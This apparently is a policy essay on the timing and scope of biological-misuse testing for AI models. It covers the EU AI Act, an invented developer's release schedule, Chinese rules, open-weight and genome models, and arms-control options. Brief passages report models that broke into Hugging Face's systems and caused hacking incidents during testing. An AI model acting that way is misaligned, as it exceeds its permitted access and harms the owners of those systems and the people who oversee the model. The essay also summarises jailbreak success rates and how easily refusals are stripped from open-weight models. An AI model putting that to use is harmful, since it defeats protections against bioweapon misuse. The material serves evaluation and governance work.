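The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start only once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available. Its proposal capped the delay at 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 months for regulated products, according to the European Commission. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Parliament and the member states rejected this flexible start and chose fixed dates. These dates match the longest delays in the Commission's proposal. Companies can now plan with more certainty, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

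The case for delay was much weaker for general-purpose models. Their providers had already had the duties for almost a year, and the Commission supervises them itself, so nobody had to wait for national authorities. Providers also had the Code of Practice to work from. No harmonised standard exists for biological evaluations either, but the EU has not asked its standards bodies to write one for these models, so waiting for one could have suspended the duties for years. A developer could still object that the Code is a poor substitute for a standard because, as the Omnibus acknowledges, it has "limited legal effect".

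### One model, from training to two months after release

Larch, the invented developer, trains another model in 2028, when all three US state laws are fully in effect. Training ends on 1 September, staff start using the model on 15 September, and Larch releases it on 10 November. Larch has signed the EU Code and has voluntary testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. The table shows when a public body would receive biological evaluation results under each arrangement.

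| Arrangement | When results are due | What the public body gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | By the date the Commission sets in a request | Whatever it asks for, including trial data |
| EU Code of Practice | Before release on 10 November | A confidential Model Report |
| California, SB 53 | By 10 November; normally every three months for internal use | A published summary; a confidential summary of risk from internal use |
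| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California; also within 30 days of Larch receiving its yearly audit | As in California; also a redacted audit report |
| CAISI agreement | No legal deadline | CAISI's own findings, if Larch provides the model |
| UK AISI agreement | No legal deadline | UK AISI's own findings, if Larch provides the model |

The first EU deadline is for notifying the Commission that the model meets the compute threshold. It falls during training or even earlier, but the notification includes no test results.

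In late September, Larch tests a version of its new model without safeguards on a set of virology questions, and it scores far higher than the company's last model. Larch probably does not have to tell any public body yet. It could give the model to CAISI and UK AISI that week, or wait until a few days before release.

Larch starts an eight-week trial with novices on 2 October to test whether the virology score reflects practical laboratory ability. The trial ends on 27 November, 17 days after the release, so the Model Report and the published summary can include the score and the fact that a trial is under way, but not the trial's result.

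Larch finishes its analysis on 8 January 2029 and finds a large uplift. The Code requires it to assess risk throughout the model's life, so it cannot ignore the finding, and the Commission can demand the data. The state laws are less helpful because Larch's model has not changed. Their main disclosure duties apply when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. Larch might break the ban on misleading statements if it kept repeating its reassuring summary from November, but the laws do not appear to set a date for correcting the summary.

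By 8 January the model has been public for 59 days. If Larch released models at the pace Anthropic set in the summer of 2026, it would release the next one on 9 January.

### Does the AI Act apply before release?

Companies often use a model themselves well before they sell it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Far fewer people can misuse a model at this stage, but staff may have a version without safeguards, and someone could steal it.

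Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the period before a model's release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The commentary in Huxiu argues that the duties therefore depend on a company putting its model on the market. On this reading, the duties did not clearly cover the research model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The commentary describes this as a structural flaw in the Act. Developers usually improve existing models step by step, so an unreleased model can have all the abilities of a finished one.

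Pistillo sets out a broader reading, which has three steps:

1. The Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU.
2. Staff rarely use a bare model. They use a system that combines the model with an interface, tools and permissions.
3. A model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

If this is right, Larch's duties begin on 15 September, when its staff start using the model, and not on 10 November.

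The third step comes from *Recital 97* of the European Union's AI Act, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. The recital exempts models used purely for internal processes, provided these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits this exception to models without systemic risk, so Larch could not rely on it. But the recital also excludes models used before market placement for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. Larch would find this exclusion hard to claim if its lawyers were using the model to draft contracts, but would have a better argument if only its engineers were using it, to build the next model.

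Another exclusion covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo considers it narrow and interprets it by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which classes small-scale experiments under controlled conditions as scientific research and work to scale up production as product development. On this reading, training a small model to study a particular flaw would be science, but using a model to improve the company's next product would not. Pistillo admits that scale is an imperfect guide, since some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

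The broader reading suits the Act's purpose better. Without it, the Act could cover a weak AI tool that a company uses internally and exempt its most powerful model. But the broader reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and depends heavily on a recital, which can help interpret the Act's articles but cannot override them. It is also unclear what counts as use "in the Union" if a company keeps a model in California and shares only its output with staff in Europe.

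If Larch releases the model, the dispute is mostly about when the Commission can step in. The Code requires signatories to assess risks during development, and their Model Reports must describe how they have used the model so far, including to build other models. The AI Office would therefore learn about September's internal use by November. If Larch never released the model, the narrower reading would leave it outside these rules. Even the broader reading excludes research and testing before anyone puts the model to use, so it might not cover tests in the first two weeks of September.

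Two press reports suggest the Commission may be moving towards the broader reading, though they don't settle the legal question. Arab 48 reports that Virkkunen, the Commission's technology commissioner, said in October 2026 that the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. Huxiu cites a Euractiv report that internal models may come under the EU's safety rules.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily told the Commission about their models' hacking incidents during testing before the incidents became public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Companies may be less open about biological results, because victims may discover a break-in, but only the company would know about an alarming virology score on an unreleased model.

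### Which tests fit before a release

Larch has ten weeks between the end of training and release. It can run question sets and automated agent tasks in the first few days, then repeat them as the model changes. An outside test like SecureBio's 18-day study of GPT-6.2 Astra also fits comfortably. A round of attacks on the safeguards does too, if Larch leaves time to fix what the testers find. A study of novices working at computers could fit if Larch recruits the participants early.

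A laboratory trial would fit the schedule only in theory. If Larch had started on 1 September, the eight weeks would have ended on 27 October, leaving two weeks to analyse the results. But Larch would have had to recruit and train the volunteers before it had a finished model. It would also have had to keep the model unchanged during the trial, or the version it released would differ from the one it had tested.

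The problem gets worse with each release. Suppose a company released a model every 60 days and, for each one, commissioned a trial as large as Active Site's, which had 153 volunteers, with results six months after the start. It would have three trials running at any time and would need more than 900 volunteers a year. Two Anthropic releases are weak evidence that this pace will last, but OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so Anthropic's pace that summer was not unusual.

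At this speed, even short delays matter. UK AISI's 17-day wait for access in September 2026 was almost as long as SecureBio's whole test.

### Starting earlier and reusing results

Testing during training would let slow studies start earlier. Larch could give novices a partly trained version in July and learn something about laboratory uplift before November. It would learn much more from a worrying result than from a reassuring one, because the finished model will probably be at least as capable, and the partly trained version may lack abilities that appear later or follow instructions too poorly to help anyone.

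A rule could also require tests at set amounts of training compute, which companies already track, but the spacing of the tests matters. Suppose Larch uses 1.6 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate over 100 days. If it must test at 10^25 operations and each time the total quadruples, the tests would fall on about day 6, day 25 and day 100, with none between day 25 and day 100. Testing after every 4 × 10^25 operations would put them on days 25, 50, 75 and 100. Either rule could miss improvements that need little extra compute, such as those from a short round of further training or access to better laboratory software. A compute rule therefore works best alongside a final test of the version Larch plans to release.

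The third option, which the Code already allows, is to reuse one model's results for similar models. This is probably the only practical way to apply laboratory trial results to most releases. If a trial finds little uplift from one model, a later model that does no better on several cheaper tests is unlikely to need its own trial.

Small differences can add up, however. If a regulator ignored any improvement of up to 10% over the previous model, six releases could raise the score by 77% without triggering a new trial. The regulator should therefore compare each model with the last one tested in the laboratory, even if several others have come out since.

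Results about safeguards are much less reusable. Anyone relying on earlier models' refusals would have missed the failure SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Refusal checks are quick enough to run before every release.

A workable schedule might be one or two laboratory trials a year for each developer, plus short tests before every release. If a new model clearly outscored the last one tested in the laboratory, the developer could either wait for a new trial or assume the model was dangerous and add safeguards, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. Virkkunen has mentioned guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. A recommended minimum of, say, four weeks for outside biological tests would help evaluators who now get only days, but four weeks would still be too short for a laboratory trial.

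## Models outside these arrangements: Chinese, open-weight and specialised biological models

Testing before release works only if a government can reach the developer in time and the developer still controls the model afterwards. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has announced a testing agreement with a Chinese developer. A developer in any country loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. A university group that trains a model on genomes may never hear from a regulator, because legislators wrote the rules for frontier models with large technology companies in mind.

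### What Chinese law requires

A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public is regulated by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Under measures in force since August 2023, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. This gives Chinese officials more influence over a launch than CAISI or UK AISI has. But the measures mostly concern what a service tells the public, including political content. They do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to people in mainland China.

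Other Chinese documents deal with biology more directly. He, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey them in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, a July paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models. The most specific is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It lists loss of control over knowledge and capabilities related to biological weapons as a risk, and it places AI applications that design pathogens in the "major" or "especially major" tier of its five risk tiers. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it does not in itself break the law.

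China's binding rules cover laboratories more thoroughly than AI models. The Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires risk classification for biotechnology research and bars individuals from possessing controlled biological equipment, with penalties of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Rules from 2023 and 2026 require institutional ethics committees to review sensitive research, including some AI research. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI safety, but the article sets general aims and does not specify any biological tests.

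None of the measures that He and colleagues describe requires a developer to send biological capability results to a public body. Chinese officials may have informal ways to get these results, and outsiders would not necessarily know.

The Shanghai team also tested the biological safeguards of six Chinese and eight American models, and found serious weaknesses in both open-weight and closed ones. This is good evidence that China has people who can test models without their developers' help, but weaker evidence of physical danger. The paper's summary says that laboratory work confirmed that some of the models' designs could be made, but the main text says that the team did not make the hazardous proteins, for safety reasons, and its claims about them rest on computer predictions.

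### Selling a Chinese model in Europe

A Chinese developer that puts a model on the EU market has the same duties under the AI Act as an American one. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, but not if their model poses a systemic risk. A Chinese company whose model exceeds the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk has the full testing and reporting duties, even if the model is open-source. Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's information requests in August 2026.

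Enforcement is harder. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, were based in Hangzhou and published the weights of a model that turned out to help novices grow viruses. The Commission could order Larch to withdraw the model, and Larch could delete it from its website, but everyone who had already downloaded it would still have it. The Commission could also fine Larch, but it might struggle to collect the fine if the company had no European offices or customers.

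The Act would be of little use against someone who removed the model's safeguards and published the altered version. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

### Testing a model that anyone can download

A government needs no agreement or law to test an open-weight model. Its scientists can download the model, run it on classified computers and remove its refusals, without the developer seeing their questions. In this respect, an open-weight model is easier to examine than a closed one. But the scientists normally get the model on the same day as everyone else, so their tests can only inform decisions made after its release.

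The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. The table shows what four of CAISI's assessments covered.

| Chinese models | Main subjects | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption | None mentioned in NIST's summary |
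| Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber, software engineering, censorship and adoption | None known |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, software, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning | Part of a general science test |
| Kimi K3 | Cyber | None known |

The science test for DeepSeek V4 Pro was FrontierScience, which NIST describes as a mix of olympiad problems and research questions in physics, chemistry and biology. A good score shows that a model can reason about biology, but it doesn't show whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. CAISI may have tested that privately, since it would have good reason not to publish the details. The assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that CAISI did not stop publishing completely. NIST compares the model with the best open-weight model "as of June 2026", the month the halt began.

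CAISI's security results are relevant to biology, although the tests covered other subjects. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. However, the safeguards on an open-weight model matter less than this comparison implies, because users can remove them.

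In a 2026 study, a RAND team led by Steph Guerra found that the open-weight models it tested had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. Guerra told RAND that many capable actors could get a strong model and remove its safeguards. She also pointed out that closed models are not tamper-proof.

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, the developer has to justify releasing the weights by what the model can do without them. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss, its open-weight model released in August 2025, by first training a copy to be as capable as possible in biology. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the copy still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold. This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it offers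 limited reassurance because o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions, and OpenAI chose both the tests and the threshold.

Few developers of open-weight models seem to account for open release when they test them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed practices for evaluating these models and reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the practices checked, and most met none.

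Tests of closed models can give governments some warning about open ones. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, a larger gap than DeepSeek's own results suggest, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If an eight-month gap applied to biology, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra in about July 2027, though RAND's finding suggests that the gap there may be smaller. A worrying result from a closed model therefore gives officials a rough deadline for getting other defences, such as DNA order screening, to work.

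### Whether to publish the weights

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, they accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that openness lets more people find and fix weaknesses, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that open weights give start-ups, teachers and governments tools they might otherwise not get. UK AISI's 17-day wait for Mythos 5.1 supports the point about governments, since no foreign government can keep a published model from British testers.

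Dario Amodei replied to the letter within days. He doubted that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and thought the opposite "at least as likely". SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that the strongest refusals are in a handful of closed models, and that these refusals protect the public much less if an attacker can switch to a capable open model that answers.

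The companies' argument about defence is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. A defender who finds a software flaw with an open model may be able to fix it the same day, whereas a vaccine takes months to develop, test and distribute. The argument about independent research applies to both fields, because outsiders can study how an open model stores dangerous knowledge, or whether a developer has removed it, without asking permission.

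Most practical proposals fall between a ban and unrestricted release. *Beyond the Binary* favours releasing models in tiers according to risk. *ABC-Bench* suggests restricting narrow abilities and leaving the rest of a model open. Developers would suppress help with evading DNA screening for everyone, but vetted researchers could still use a model to design DNA fragments or run laboratory robots. A developer could do this by leaving some material out of the training data, but would have to check that users could not easily restore the ability. Guerra would prefer tamper-resistant safeguards, though she says it is unclear whether anyone will manage to build them.

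### Models trained on genomes

A model that writes genomes poses a different kind of risk from a chatbot that explains laboratory methods. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, predicts the effects of mutations and writes new genetic sequences, but it cannot answer a virologist's questions. Chan and colleagues report that scientists have used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses were fairly close relatives of known ones, and no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that works.

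Compute thresholds do not cover such models. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data. This puts the largest version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, at about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is about a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 2% of the threshold in the three US state laws. Evo 2 would fall outside these rules even with more compute, because it is not a general-purpose model. Its estimated compute does exceed the 10^23 threshold that the revoked Executive Order 14110 set for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

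Lowering the general threshold to 10^24 would cover many ordinary chatbots but still leave out Evo 2. A separate threshold for biological models, like the one in the revoked order, would cover Evo 2, but a smaller biological model could fall below it. Compute is also a poor measure of danger here, because a model trained on plant genomes could use as much compute as one trained on viruses that infect people.

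Specialised models are also numerous and mostly open. One survey described by Chan and colleagues found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The researchers assessed 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. Of those they considered potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. A tool's potential for misuse was not correlated with how hard it was to get, which suggests that developers were not restricting the most worrying tools.

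Researchers test specialised biological models by comparing their predictions with laboratory measurements, or by making some of their harmless designs and seeing whether they work. Question sets and red-team conversations are of little use for these models. The laboratory experiments are mostly meant to show that a model is useful for science. To assess misuse, an evaluator would have to ask about traits such as transmissibility or resistance to vaccines, and checking the answers in a laboratory could create the danger that the test was meant to prevent.

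General-purpose models may reduce the expertise needed to use specialised ones. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents built on language models could carry out initial interactions with biological tools. They recommend targeted tests of agents' design abilities. CAISI, UK AISI or the AI Office could add such tests to their work on frontier models without new powers over the developers of biological tools. These tests would cover a novice who uses a chatbot to run a genome model, but not a trained biologist who uses the genome model directly.

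Proposals to deal with the specialised models themselves mostly concern data and access:

- **Leaving out dangerous data.** Evo 2's developers tried to exclude viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored a modest ability through further training, so this measure slows a skilled user but does not stop one.
- **Managed access.** Researchers would prove who they are before using the most sensitive tools and data. RAND cites the existing controls on human genome data as a precedent. Companies already restrict many of their own tools, and Guerra is more worried about open ones from universities and research institutes, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).
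- **Duties linked to capability.** Chan and colleagues want responsibilities to increase with what a biological tool can do, whatever its size. Someone would first have to define the capabilities and find safe ways to measure them.
- **Screening DNA orders.** The Biosecurity Modernization Act, a US Senate bill, would make screening compulsory. This would apply whichever model produced a design, but existing software often looks for similarity to known threats and may miss designs that differ from them.

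Managed access looks the most promising for new tools, because it preserves legitimate research and does not depend on a compute threshold. It can do little about tools that people have already downloaded. Public funders could help earlier by requiring a misuse assessment before their grant-holders publish a model's weights.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons and requires them to prevent such work on their territory. The ban covers biological agents of any origin and does not rely on a list, so it would apply to a virus designed with AI. In their paper, He and colleagues say that traditional frameworks, including the Convention, focus on states and lists of known pathogens. They are right about states, but the point about lists does not apply to the Convention's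 ban.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could agree, without amending the treaty, that their duty to prevent weapons work includes testing AI models for biological misuse and screening DNA orders. A government that did neither would then have to explain itself at the Convention's regular meetings. It would not be inspected, though, because the Convention has no inspectors and no routine way to check compliance. Negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member, including the United States and China, can veto an investigation.

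The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. AI could make such a programme even easier to hide. Suppose a military institute trained a genome model on dangerous viruses and described the work as vaccine research. The claim might be true, but the same model could help to design a weapon, and no other country would have a right to inspect the model, its training data or the laboratory. Tests of commercial models would not reveal the work. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. AI might help analysts notice suspicious purchases or publications, but someone would still have to visit the laboratory to find out whether they were part of a weapons programme.

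### What the United States and China could agree

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Biological misuse by terrorists is one of the easier subjects for such talks, because a pandemic could reach both countries and neither would gain from it. According to He and colleagues, scientists at the International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in London in April 2026, recommended that states recognise the common threat, set up tiered oversight and coordinate the screening of DNA orders. Screening needs coordination because a customer refused by a manufacturer in one country can try a manufacturer in another. RAND (2026) found that several of the nine defences in its August strategy are less effective if the United States acts alone.

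The two governments could start by agreeing to warn each other when a test shows that a widely available model gives novices substantial help. They could share the result while keeping the test questions secret. If the model is open-weight, each side could run it to check the other's claim, which is rarely possible in arms control. A later agreement might require developers in both countries to test highly capable models for biological capabilities before publishing their weights. That would be harder to verify, because outsiders can see that a company has released a model but not what it tested beforehand.

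Each government would also have to believe that the other's warnings were about safety. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, as NIST reported. After that, a Chinese official might see a biological warning from the same agency as an attempt to discredit a competitor.

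China may also be reluctant to limit the open release of AI models. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in AI, and two days later, on 19 July, Alibaba announced that its next model would be open. But *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian research institute ASPI, points out that the phrase is a political slogan dating from 2017 and means more than publishing weights. Xi could therefore accept limits on a few dangerous models without abandoning the slogan.
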